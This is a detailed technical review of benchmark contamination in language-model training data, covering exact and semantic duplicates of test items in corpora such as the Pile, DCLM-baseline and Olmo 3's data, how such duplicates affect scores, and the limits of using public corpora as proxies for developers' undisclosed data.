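For a sample of 1,000 items, a rate near 30% has a sampling margin of error of about three percentage points. Xu and colleagues report 32.6% for ARC-Challenge in one table and 34.1% in another. Small differences between benchmarks therefore mean little, but most of the differences here are much larger.

Some of the zeros are due to the benchmark's age. GPQA appeared in November 2023, almost a year after the last text in DCLM-baseline, so neither corpus could have contained a copy of it. GSM8K and HumanEval appeared after the Pile's cutoff and about a year before DCLM-baseline's, which left little time for copies to spread. Xu and colleagues found 5.5% of the GSM8K items and 0.9% of the GPQA items in a web crawl from January 2025, so zeros in the older corpora don't show that a benchmark is resistant to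 leaks.

MMLU appeared in September 2020, and the Pile contains no text from that month or later. The 13.2% of MMLU questions found in the Pile therefore almost certainly came from the exams and practice sites that MMLU's makers used, or from other pages with the same questions, rather than from copies of MMLU. Keeping the benchmark's own files secret would not have kept these questions out of the Pile, because they were already on the web.

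ARC is more than two years older than the newest text in the Pile, so its age cannot explain the jump in ARC-Challenge from 1.4% in the Pile to 32.6% in DCLM-baseline. The corpora's sizes and sources may explain it. DCLM-baseline is about 13 times as large and draws on every Common Crawl snapshot before 2023, whereas most of the Pile comes from other sources. A page that was online only in 2018 could therefore be in DCLM-baseline even if it was gone by 2020. Older snapshots may matter for SQuAD too. The Pile includes Wikipedia, but editors had about four years to change the articles that SQuAD quotes, and the snapshots behind DCLM-baseline may preserve the older wording.

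How much of a benchmark appears in a corpus also depends on where its questions came from. Crowdworkers wrote original questions for WinoGrande, and Xu and colleagues found none of them in either corpus, even though they had been public for more than three years when data collection for DCLM-baseline ended. But crowdworkers also wrote original questions for OpenbookQA, and more than a tenth of them were in the Pile, which includes research papers that quote them.

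How contaminated a benchmark appears can depend heavily on the threshold. In DCLM-baseline, none of HellaSwag's items is dirty, so it counts as clean at an 80% threshold. But about a third of its items are suspicious, which would make it one of the most contaminated benchmarks in the table at a 20% threshold.

Li and colleagues checked whether the overlaps had helped a seven-billion-parameter model they had trained on DCLM-baseline. They called a test item dirty if more than 80% of its tokens lay in shared sequences of at least ten tokens. Leaving out the dirty items hardly changed the model's scores. On SQuAD and BoolQ, two reading-comprehension benchmarks with high overlap, the model did slightly better on the remaining items. The dirty items may differ in difficulty from the rest, but the result suggests that SQuAD's 40% rate, the highest in the table, is one of the least worrying.

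### How often the answer appears with the question

Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to sort the dirty items into four types according to whether the answer appeared near the question. The table gives each type's share of the dirty items in the Pile, DCLM-baseline and the January 2025 crawl.

| Type | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Question with the answer as the benchmark gives it | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58% | A web page has an MMLU question about extending customers' credit from 30 to 60 days, with the same four options and the correct one named below them |
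| 2. Question with the answer in other words | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% | A research paper turns an OpenbookQA question about a hunting hawk into a statement that the hawk will swoop on a gecko, the correct option |
| 3. Question without the answer | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% | A page lists an ARC-Easy question about measuring the distance between galaxies, with its four options, but does not mark the right one |
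| 4. Accidental match | 3.1% | 1% | 3% | The CSQA question about where to buy vegetables occurs among unrelated sentences |

The columns each add up to about 97% to 98%. The answer was close to the question for 77% of the dirty items in the Pile, 85% in DCLM-baseline and 64% in the 2025 crawl, counting the first two types together.

Some of these answers did not meaningfully leak. For SQuAD and for CoQA, a benchmark of conversations about a passage, Xu and colleagues searched for the passage instead of the question. SQuAD's answers are phrases from the passage, so any copy of the passage contains them, even if nobody posted the question. By their counts, these two benchmarks account for 493 of the 1,737 dirty items in DCLM-baseline, or 28%. Multiple-choice questions have a similar problem. A page that lists all the options includes the correct one, so Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to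 check whether the page also marked it as correct. A model that small probably misclassified some of these pages.

The method can also miss answers. GPT-4o-mini received only the 400 characters on either side of a single match, which would exclude an answer key at the foot of a long quiz or a solution on another page with the same question. These errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody has measured their size. It is still reasonable to conclude that exam and quiz questions on the web usually have their answers nearby, since people post such questions mainly for practice.

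The 2025 crawl has a larger share of questions without answers partly because of one dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Most of the crawl's dirty GSM8K items come from this dataset, which pairs copied GSM8K problems with faulty solutions to test whether a model can spot errors. A model trained on it would see the real questions with wrong answers, which might even lower its GSM8K score.

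### How test questions reach the web

Many questions were on the web before anyone put them into a benchmark. The problems in AIME-2024 come from an American mathematics competition, and Xu and colleagues traced one to the Art of Problem Solving site, which publishes the competition's exams with their answers. They traced an MMLU question to a site of multiple-choice exercises in that question's field. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix reported faults in open-source software. One of its tasks appeared on a site that records proposed changes to such software, although the extract did not include the fix.

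Other copies come from people who reuse benchmark questions, as in the GSM8K problems with faulty solutions. Online quizzes can also borrow them. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) argues that new benchmarks spread so quickly through repositories, forums and derived datasets that developers cannot reliably keep them out of new corpora. It adds that restricting access to the original files may not prevent this.

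Code repositories are a third source. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues found much of GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE on GitHub, but no copies of those files in the unfiltered web snapshot behind C4. Dolma, a corpus built two years later, includes a large collection of code taken directly from GitHub, and that collection contains whole test sets. Because an ordinary web crawl can miss such files, searching only web pages can badly underestimate how much benchmark text a model was trained on if its developer also collected code.

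Finally, people quote test questions to discuss them. Xu and colleagues found a GPQA question in a blog post whose author used it, with permission, to show how hard the benchmark is. They also found an OpenbookQA question in a research paper about answering such questions, and a BIG-Bench Hard question in the change history of a Hugging Face repository, where it served as a worked example. Quotation usually exposes only a few items, but these can come from benchmarks whose makers have tried to keep the questions off the open web.

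These routes make canary strings less useful. A copy of a benchmark's file may contain the string, but an exam that predates the benchmark cannot, and someone who quotes a single question is unlikely to include it.

A search of web text cannot reveal every way that benchmark text enters training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, lists web pages that quote benchmarks, public datasets that include test splits, and synthetic data generated from benchmark problems. A developer may add either of the last two without taking anything from a web crawl.

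### Why rates from different studies cannot be compared directly

QNLI, which pairs a Wikipedia sentence with a question, is the clearest example of how far two rates can differ, because both studies searched the same corpus, C4. Dodge and colleagues looked for the two parts separately and found 53.6% of the sentences (2,931 of 5,463) but only 1.8% of the questions (97). Elazar and colleagues required both parts to appear in the same document and found 0.13% of the items, or about seven.

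All three figures can be correct. Wikipedia sentences are common on the web, but the questions appear mainly in QNLI and in SQuAD, the dataset they come from. For judging whether QNLI leaked, 0.13% is the most relevant figure, and quoting 53.6% would be seriously misleading. RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, shows a similar gap. Dodge and colleagues found 6.0% of the first sentences and 10.8% of the second in C4, while Elazar and colleagues found both together for 0.2% of the items.

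The *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024) collected 432 reports of contamination in corpora and models, covering 91 datasets. It counted any rate above 0% as contamination, so a test set with one matching item counts the same as one that leaked completely. The collection is useful for finding reported leaks, but its totals don't measure how serious they are.

Even studies that agree on what a match is may use different denominators. Xu and colleagues report the share of a benchmark that is in the corpus, which is 27.7% for MMLU in DCLM-baseline. Li and colleagues report the share of the corpus's documents that contain benchmark questions. They flagged a document if it contained an MMLU question and at least one of its answer options, which was true of 0.007% of documents in DCLM-baseline and 0.001% in a one-tenth sample of Dolma. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality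 Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports matching documents per billion tokens. It counts documents that share a sequence of ten words or tokens with any of several benchmarks, and gives a figure of 365 per billion tokens for DCLM. About 18% of these, or 66 per billion tokens, match MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of MMLU questions.

A rough conversion shows that these figures are compatible. DCLM-baseline has about 3.2 billion documents, 0.007% of which is about 224,000. It has 3.8 trillion tokens, so 66 documents per billion tokens comes to about 250,000. The two totals are this close partly by luck, since the matching rules differ and MMLU-Redux covers only part of MMLU, but they are clearly of the same order. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so 224,000 documents would average 16 per question. Many are probably false positives, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose a rule that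 would flag too much. Many others are probably near-copies of one another, since a stricter check for duplicates would have removed 85% of the corpus. Even so, a few hundred thousand documents are more than enough to hold over a quarter of MMLU, though they make up a negligible part of DCLM-baseline.

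## Test questions that reappear in different words

A search for exact wording misses reworded test questions. For example, the test set of the mathematics benchmark MATH includes a question on how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, found that the training set includes a question on how many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11. The two questions are equivalent but share no run of more than two words.

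A semantic duplicate is a training text that poses or solves the same problem as a benchmark item in different words. To count them, researchers have to compare meanings instead of strings and decide how similar two problems must be to qualify.

### How alike two problems must be

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) defines a training text as a semantic duplicate of a test item if being able to solve the problem in the text is enough to solve the item. The text counts as a duplicate even if its writer never saw the benchmark.

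The table shows how this definition applies to four hard cases from two programming benchmarks, MBPP (short Python exercises for beginners) and CodeForces (contest problems). The case with renamed variables comes from *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (Riddell, Ni and Cohan, 2024), and the other three come from Spiesberger and colleagues.

| Case | Test item | Training text | Duplicate? |
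|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Sort a dictionary by value | A line of Python that does this, below the same instruction in Chinese | Yes |
| Renamed variables | Check whether all numbers in a list are different | A function that applies the same check to a graph | Yes, if code without a question counts |
| More general problem | Find the largest surplus of 0s over 1s in any stretch of a binary string | Find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers | Yes |
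| Textbook exercise on the same topic | Decide whether six of a set of sticks can form two triangles | Decide whether three of a set of sticks can form a triangle | No |

The third case is debatable. Counting each 0 as 1 and each 1 as −1 turns the test item into the general problem, but a model that can solve the general problem could still miss that step. It is also hard to tell a duplicate from a related exercise. In one CodeForces problem, the task is to find the fewest colours needed so that two numbers have different colours whenever their bitwise XOR is prime. A training text contains the same problem for numbers whose difference is prime. Spiesberger and colleagues' method labelled the pair as only related, but colouring each number by its remainder after division by 4 solves both, except in a few very small cases.

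Developers differ on which similar texts count as contamination. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) counts a training text if it reveals the method for a test question, but not if it only resembles the question in style. *IronLLM* (2026) does not count related examples that were constructed independently. *TRACER* (Di, Huang and Zhang, 2026) uses three grades of overlap instead of one cut-off: functionally identical, nearly identical and shared logic. Yang and colleagues left open how to classify a pair of GSM8K problems, both about family members' ages, that differ only in the names and numbers.

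### Early evidence from rewritten questions and matching programs

In 2023, Yang and colleagues showed that training on rephrased test questions can raise scores greatly, though less than training on exact copies does. They trained small models on questions that GPT-4 had rephrased. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. Gains this large may not be typical, since the MMLU models trained on the rewritten test 16 times. A search for shared ten-word sequences found none of the rephrased MMLU questions in the three subjects they checked, partly because GPT-4 had kept rewriting each question until an overlap check no longer flagged it.

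Yang and colleagues looked for rephrased test questions in real datasets by retrieving the training texts closest in meaning to each question and asking GPT-4 whether any of them rephrased it. They found rephrased versions of 31 of HumanEval's 164 problems in a small sample of The Stack, a public collection of code, and of 14 in a sample of RedPajama's code. They also found rephrased versions of 21 in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 exercises generated by an OpenAI model. Developers can therefore add test problems to their training data by generating exercises with a model, even if they copy nothing from a benchmark.

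Riddell and colleagues searched The Stack and the Pile for the reference solutions to MBPP and HumanEval problems instead of the questions. They compared each solution with every stretch of code of the same length, kept the 500 closest and ran them through a plagiarism detector that ignores variable names. They counted a problem as seen if either comparison gave a perfect score. By this measure, The Stack contained 20.8% of MBPP's solutions and 18.9% of HumanEval's, although its makers had already removed text that matched the two benchmarks. The Pile contained 3.6% of MBPP's solutions and 12.2% of HumanEval's.

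StarCoderBase, a model trained on The Stack, solved 71.2% of the 104 MBPP problems it had seen and 33.8% of the rest. Those 104 problems do not seem to be easier, because CodeGen-NL, which was trained on the Pile, solved only 11.5% of them, against 19.6% of the whole benchmark. This is better evidence than a comparison between small and large models, because the two models had seen different problems. The same check does not work for HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 problems seen in the Pile were also in The Stack.

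The plagiarism detector also makes mistakes. It scored a function that counts numbers at or below zero as a perfect match for one that counts positive numbers.

### Searching Olmo 3's training data by meaning

Spiesberger and colleagues applied a similar search to far more data. They chose Olmo 3 because its training data is public. The search had four steps:

1. They sampled 1% of the pretraining and midtraining data, keeping each source's share the same, and took all the post-training data for the model's instruction-following version. They left out the data with long documents. This gave about 350 million texts to compare with each test item.
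2. An embedding model converted every text and test item into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 if they point the same way and near 0 if they are unrelated.
3. For each test item and dataset, they took 100 texts from the most similar 0.1%, in some analyses the closest 100 and in others a random 100.
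4. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether each of these texts was a duplicate. It counted near-copies, restatements and more general problems, but not texts that solved only part of the item.

The search found at least one duplicate for each of the 257 MBPP items. It also found duplicates for 78% of the 468 CodeForces problems according to the first version of the study, or 76% according to *soft contamination*, a later summary on co-author Gavin Leech's website.

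Spiesberger and colleagues compared the judge's labels with their own on about 20 pairs of each type. The judge missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training text was a more general problem, and 16.5% of such pairs for MBPP. It wrongly accepted none of the unrelated CodeForces pairs and 4.5% of the unrelated MBPP pairs. They conclude that their estimates are, if anything, too low.

That is plausible for the share of pairs that are duplicates, but less so for the share of items with at least one duplicate. If the judge examines 100 texts for an item and wrongly accepts 1% of them, it will find a false duplicate for 63% of the items that have no real duplicate. A check on 23 unrelated pairs is too small to rule out a 1% error rate. Di and colleagues' tests of a similar method don't settle this either. With GPT-5 as the judge, the method scored 0.92 on a scale where 1 means no misses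 and no false alarms, but about half of their 540 pairs overlapped, a far higher share than in a corpus.

The judge accepted fewer than 1% of the pairs with a similarity below about 0.35 and between 60% and 85% of those above 0.8, so it was not accepting texts at random. When given only the closest text, it still found duplicates for 90% of MBPP items, but for only 28% of CodeForces problems. The number of texts the judge examines therefore has little effect on the MBPP result but a large effect on the CodeForces one. Searching all the pretraining data instead of 1% would presumably find more duplicates for both.

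Spiesberger and colleagues then had a language model sort 1,150 CodeForces pairs and 1,200 MBPP pairs by the form of the duplicate.

| Form of duplicate | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same wording | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Different programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Different human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Complementary problem, such as keeping even numbers instead of removing odd ones | 1.6% | 4.1% |
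| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem with the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Nearly two thirds of the CodeForces duplicates are different problems that share an algorithm. If "duplicate" means only the same question in different words, the figure should be well below 76%.

The judge also compared only the problems, not the solutions, and some of the solutions are wrong. In one published example, a CodeForces game in which Bob tries to minimise Alice's score comes with a program in which Bob maximises it. Training on such texts may do little to raise a model's score. *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaMA and StarCoder on code from their own training data and on altered versions of it. The models did better, by roughly 6% to 22% depending on the task and measure, only where they had seen the input and the correct output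 together. Seeing only one of the two, or both in separate places, made no significant difference.

All these duplicates had survived the Olmo team's decontamination, which looks for shared wording. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed the methods described for nine model releases, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5, and every named method relied on wording. Only Gemini 2.5's report mentioned a check for meaning, and it didn't explain how the check worked. Some developers have since checked for similar meaning as well. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes a similarity search that used a language model as a judge and removed 20,671 post-training examples. These made up only 0.09% of the data but matched 6% of the questions in 30 benchmarks.

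### Whether semantic duplicates raise scores

To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3, meaning that they trained it further, on a small set of duplicates of half of a benchmark's items, with worked answers. They then tested the model on both halves. From MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, they used only the murder mysteries, each with two suspects, and made duplicates by writing a new story around the same chain of clues. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, and MBPP, a set of Python programming problems, they had language models rephrase the questions. For MBPP, the language models also wrote alternative solutions.

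The table gives accuracy on the half with duplicates in the training data, then on the other half. A single figure means the training data contained no duplicates.

| Training texts | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 36.9% | 46.4% |
| Exact copies | 87.9% / 87.3% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.8% / 86.2% | 39.2% / 36.2% | 55.1% / 53.6% |
| Similar texts that are not duplicates | 68.6% | 22.9% | 48.8% |

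The standard errors are between one and four points, so semantic duplicates clearly helped on MuSR, probably helped on MBPP and did nothing on ZebraLogic. One heavier rewrite of the ZebraLogic puzzles lowered accuracy by almost nine points. ZebraLogic is also a poor test case, because Olmo 3's post-training data already contained exact copies of about half its puzzles.

On MuSR, the model improved as much on the unseen half of the mysteries as on the half it had seen versions of in training. The training data contained no duplicates of the unseen mysteries, only other mysteries of the same kind. The gain therefore seems to come from practice with this type of puzzle, which is closer to training on the test task than to memorising answers.

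Texts that were merely similar did not measurably help on any of the three benchmarks. The MuSR result is weak evidence because Olmo 3's data contains nothing like a MuSR mystery. The closest texts had a similarity of only about 0.40, which makes them almost arbitrary. MBPP is a fairer test, and similar texts raised accuracy on it by 2.4 points, which is within the margin of error.

A second experiment used a more realistic proportion of duplicates. In Olmo 3's data, about 4 in every 10,000 texts seemed to be duplicates of any given MBPP item. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore took 10,000 ordinary post-training examples and replaced 500 of them with MuSR duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries. The table shows accuracy on the seen and unseen halves after ten passes through the data.

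| Model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 52.5% / 51.0% | 69.4% / 62.4% | 75.5% / 51.2% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 60.4% / 59.0% | 73.6% / 68.9% | 99.2% / 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 62.3% / 63.3% | 77.6% / 74.7% | 100.0% / 75.0% |

Training on semantic duplicates raised accuracy on unseen mysteries by 10 to 11 points in all three models. *Soft contamination* had reported 13 to 19 points for an earlier version of the experiment. The result is weakest for Olmo 3, which showed no gain on unseen mysteries after five passes. Part of the later gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse.

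The share of duplicates in this experiment's training data is realistic only for a benchmark like MBPP, because the web is full of beginners' programming exercises. The search found only a few duplicates per CodeForces problem and none for MuSR, yet murder mysteries made up 5% of the training data.

### What the control benchmarks can show

Spiesberger and colleagues describe the gains as "shallow generalization", meaning that the model gets better at one benchmark without getting better at the ability it is supposed to measure. They also tested the models on control benchmarks from similar fields. After training on semantic duplicates of MuSR, Olmo 3's score on True Detective, another set of mysteries, rose only from 28.3% to 29.3%. Scores on ARC-Challenge, the control for ZebraLogic, did not change.

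They admit that these controls are weak. Olmo 3 does little better than chance on True Detective, so the test may be too hard to show an improvement, though Qwen3 did improve modestly on it. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. HumanEval was the best-matched control, since it asks for short Python programs, as MBPP does. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, a larger gain than on MBPP itself, so at least for programming, some of what the model learned was useful beyond the benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend that evaluators report a control on which the model already scores well above chance.

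### Whether a common exercise is a leak

Many of these duplicates look like ordinary study material. One MBPP problem is to write a function that computes the volume of a sphere, and the judge matched it to a two-line C program for the same formula, which gives the wrong answer because C rounds 4/3 down to 1. People often write such programs without having heard of MBPP, and training on them is more like practicing for an exam than cheating on it.

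The dates support this objection. The Pile is older than both MBPP and HumanEval, so the solutions that Riddell and colleagues found in it cannot have been copied from either benchmark. They are either older programs that do the same thing or false matches. Di and colleagues address this objection by discarding pairs in which either task is trivial, such as computing an average, because tutorials and textbooks often reuse these tasks.

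Spiesberger and colleagues say that many such texts probably arose independently, and they do not claim that the texts leaked from a benchmark. They worry that a high score may show only that the model has seen similar problems before. They acknowledge that this may not matter to users if training covers all common tasks. But they argue that developers should then say that the scores measure this coverage, and that the model may still fail on an unfamiliar task.

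Both sides have a point, and which one matters more depends on what the score is supposed to predict. People who use a model for everyday programming mostly ask for common functions, so familiarity with them is part of the ability they care about. Contest problems are supposed to test whether a model can find a method for itself, and training text that demonstrates the method undermines that test. Semantic duplicates are therefore a more serious problem for CodeForces than for MBPP, even though the search found far fewer of them.

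### What a "clean" wording search leaves open

A wording search that finds nothing shows only that the corpus has no close copy of the benchmark. Elazar and colleagues found none of HumanEval in RedPajama, but Yang and colleagues found rephrased versions of 8.5% of its problems in a sample of the same corpus. A search by meaning can also miss translated questions. An English embedding model missed nearly all the questions that Yang and colleagues had translated into Chinese, while a multilingual one caught most of them. Abbas and colleagues raised English scores by training on Arabic translations, so such misses can matter.

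Semantic duplicates also make estimated performance gain unreliable, even if the search finds all of them, because training on duplicates of some test items can raise scores on the rest. In the first fine-tuning experiment, half of the MuSR mysteries had duplicates in the training data. Olmo 3 scored 86.0% on all the mysteries and 86.2% on the half without duplicates. An auditor who knew exactly which mysteries had duplicates would therefore estimate a gain of −0.2 points, although the training had raised the model's score by 20 points.

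## Inferring from a public corpus what a developer collected from the web

A search of a public corpus shows only what that corpus contains. To say anything about a model whose training data is undisclosed, an outsider needs a further argument, which has three premises:

1. The benchmark item is on public web pages.
2. The developer collected at least one of those pages before the training cutoff.
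3. At least one of the collected copies survived the developer's processing.

If all three are true, the item was in the training data. Outsiders also argue in the other direction, from an item's absence to a clean model. For that, the item must be missing from the developer's web text, and a fourth premise must hold as well:

4. The item did not enter the training data by another route, such as licensed or generated text.

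Premises 3 and 4 depend on what the developer removed and added after collecting web pages. Premises 1 and 2 concern the web and the crawl, so outsiders can partly test them. Finding an item in a corpus of web pages almost proves premise 1, unless the match is accidental. Failing to find it is much weaker evidence that premise 1 is false, because every public corpus holds only a small part of the web.

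### Why a developer's web text may be similar

The main argument for using a public corpus as a proxy is that developers draw on the same sources, including Common Crawl, GitHub, Wikipedia and archives of scientific papers. *Beyond Scale* (2023), a study of diversity in training text, matches GPT-3's main sources with public ones: C4 for the filtered Common Crawl pages, a collection of Wikipedia articles for the Wikipedia text, and parts of the Pile for the other web pages and books. *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (Li, Guerin and Lin, 2023) puts Common Crawl's share of the training data at over 80% for both GPT-3 and Meta's first LLaMA models.

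Those models date from 2020 and 2023, when developers disclosed more about their sources. For current commercial models, the similarity is an assumption. Several large developers also run their own web crawlers, so they may have pages that Common Crawl lacks.

Some evidence comes from *Speak, Memory* (2023), which tested how well GPT-4, a closed model, knew individual books. The researchers gave the model passages with a character's name removed and counted how often it supplied the right name. They then took 10 ten-word sequences from each book and counted exact matches in Google, Bing, C4 and the Pile. The table shows the rank correlation between GPT-4's accuracy and the number of matches. It is 1 if both rank the books in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

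| Books published | Google | Bing | C4 | The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1928 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| After 1928 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.21 |

How well a public corpus works as a proxy can depend on the kind of text. The public corpora are a good guide to GPT-4's knowledge of the older books, which are out of copyright, but a much weaker guide to its knowledge of the newer ones. The Pile is the best of the four sources for the older books and the worst for the newer ones.

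Even the strong correlations do not establish premise 2. The researchers suspect that popularity explains both the matches and GPT-4's knowledge. A popular book has many copies both on the web and elsewhere, so GPT-4 could know it well without having trained on any page in C4. Benchmark questions are also much less widely copied than famous novels. Google returned an average of 2,590 results for a ten-word sequence from *Alice in Wonderland*, whereas a test question may be on only a few pages.

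### How much rates vary between crawls

If all Common Crawl snapshots contained roughly the same benchmark questions, it would matter little which snapshots a developer had used. Xu and colleagues publish contamination rates for six snapshots from 2025 in their online *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*. The table shows the share of dirty items (those with at least 80% overlap) for nine benchmarks. MGSM consists of 250 GSM8K problems in English and in translation, and MATH-500 is a selection from MATH.

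| Benchmark | January | February | March | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.0% | 0.8% | 6.9% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 7.3% |
| MGSM | 5.6% | 1.6% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 72.8% | 6.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 13.3% |
| SQuAD | 2.7% | 33.0% | 10.1% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 8.5% |
| OpenbookQA | 14.6% | 30.2% | 13.2% | 13.4% | 13.2% | 12.2% |
| MATH-500 | 0.6% | 7.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 8.2% |
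| ARC-Challenge | 11.9% | 4.0% | 3.1% | 3.8% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| MMLU | 13.5% | 9.0% | 12.1% | 11.5% | 11.7% | 9.2% |
| WinoGrande | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GSM8K rose from 0.7% in April to 74.2% in May, then fell to 7.3% in June. SQuAD rose from 2.7% to 33.0% in one month and had fallen to 1.5% two months later. But MMLU stayed between 9.0% and 13.5%.

The size of the crawls does not explain the GSM8K jump. The crawls shrank from 2.74 billion pages in April (Vaughan, *April 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2025) to 2.47 billion in May (Vaughan, *May 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2025) and 2.38 billion in June (Common Crawl, *June 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2025).

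The choice of pages is a more likely cause. In each of these three crawls, 26% to 31% of the pages had addresses that Common Crawl had never visited. The share was still 31% in the crawl described in Common Crawl's *May 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). Common Crawl attributes monthly changes in the number of pages to the starting addresses it has available, its schedule for revisiting pages and technical problems. These factors presumably also affect which pages a crawl includes.

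Before the March 2025 crawl, Common Crawl cut off pages after one mebibyte, roughly a million characters, so it could lose the end of a long file of test questions. It changed this limit in March, which may have contributed to differences between crawls earlier in the year. The change cannot explain the jump in May or the fall in June, because the April, May and June crawls all came after it.

The most plausible explanation is that a few pages hold most of the matching questions. Most of January's GSM8K matches, for example, came from the Hugging Face dataset of faulty solutions. The March rates also suggest a single source. That month, 89 of the 250 MGSM problems were dirty. Xu and colleagues searched for 1,000 of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, so their sample should have included about 67 of those 89. They found 69 dirty GSM8K problems in total, so nearly all of them were probably MGSM problems,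 as one would expect if the crawl had picked up part of MGSM but no copy of GSM8K itself. In May the two rates were almost equal, which suggests a source that covered the whole GSM8K test set. This is an inference from the rates, since the monitoring system does not list the pages responsible.

The range for AIME 2024, from 3.3% to 40%, looks large partly because the benchmark has only 30 problems, so the rates correspond to one problem and 12 problems. The benchmark combines two 15-question exams, so one page with a complete exam could account for the whole increase.

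Measurement error explains a smaller part of the jump of more than 70 points. For GSM8K in the January crawl, Xu and colleagues report contamination of 5.5% in one table of their paper, 7.6% (76 of 1,000 items) in another and 5.0% online. These differences of two or three points are too small to produce the jump.

Developers usually combine many snapshots, which evens out some of the variation, but a single snapshot can still greatly change how much of a benchmark they collect. A developer who collected all six would have at least 74.2% of the GSM8K sample, but leaving out May's would reduce that to between 7.3% and 20.7%, depending on how much the matches in the other five overlap. Older snapshots matter too, since the match rate for ARC-Challenge never exceeds 11.9% in the 2025 crawls but reaches about a third in DCLM-baseline.

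### Why the number of separate copies matters

MMLU's rate is probably steadier than GSM8K's because copies of MMLU's questions are spread over many sites. MMLU's makers published a list of web addresses so that developers could exclude those pages. Li, Guerin and Lin found that the listed pages accounted for only 1.5% of the contaminated questions they identified, and the entire sites hosting those pages for only 21%. For HellaSwag, in contrast, a few sites supplied most of the matches.

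Suppose an item appears on k web pages, and a developer collects each page independently with a probability of 0.1, an invented figure. The probability of collecting at least one copy is then 1 − 0.9ᵏ.

| Independent copies (k) | Probability of collecting at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

Most developers will have collected an item that has 20 independent copies on the web, but only one in ten will have collected an item that has a single copy, even if that copy is in the proxy corpus.

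Copies are often not collected independently. If all 20 are on one site, and the developer either crawls the whole site or skips it, the probability that it collected at least one copy stays at 10%. If the copies are spread evenly over four such sites, and the developer crawls or skips each site independently, the probability is 34%.

The same reasoning explains why a rate can jump. Suppose each of a benchmark's 1,000 questions has one copy. If the copies are on 1,000 unrelated pages, the developer will collect about 10% of the benchmark, give or take two percentage points. If one file contains all 1,000, the developer has a 10% chance of collecting the entire benchmark and otherwise collects none of it. The expected rate is the same, but in the second case finding the file in a proxy is only weak evidence about whether the developer has it.

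A page in Common Crawl had only a small chance of being included in the Pile. *Dated Data* (2024) reports that the Pile's Common Crawl pages come from 22 random chunks out of the 3,679 in Common Crawl's releases from 2013 to 2020, or 0.6%. A question with copies in 20 different chunks would have had only an 11% chance of being in at least one of the 22. The Pile's other sources raise the chance of inclusion, but a question's absence from the Pile is still weak evidence that it was not on the web.

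### Comparing the Pile with Llama 1's training corpus

The best test of a proxy is to run the same search on it and on the training corpus it stands in for. Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta, came close to this when they searched for their 13 benchmarks in both the Pile and the corpus used to train Meta's Llama 1 models.

| Result | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Many items flagged in both corpora | BIG-Bench Hard, HumanEval, HellaSwag, MMLU, PIQA, TriviaQA |
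| Many items flagged in Llama 1's corpus, none in the Pile | GSM8K, MATH, MBPP |
| Items flagged for only one model from each family | Natural Questions |
| No items flagged in either corpus | COPA, SIQA (social situations), DM Contest (programming contests) |

More than half the items in eight of the 13 benchmarks were flagged as contaminated when checked against Llama 1's corpus. When checked against the Pile, only four benchmarks had around half or more of their items flagged. An outsider who used the Pile as a proxy for Llama 1's corpus would have identified most of the contaminated benchmarks but missed three that developers cited often. They would also have underestimated the rate for nearly all the others.

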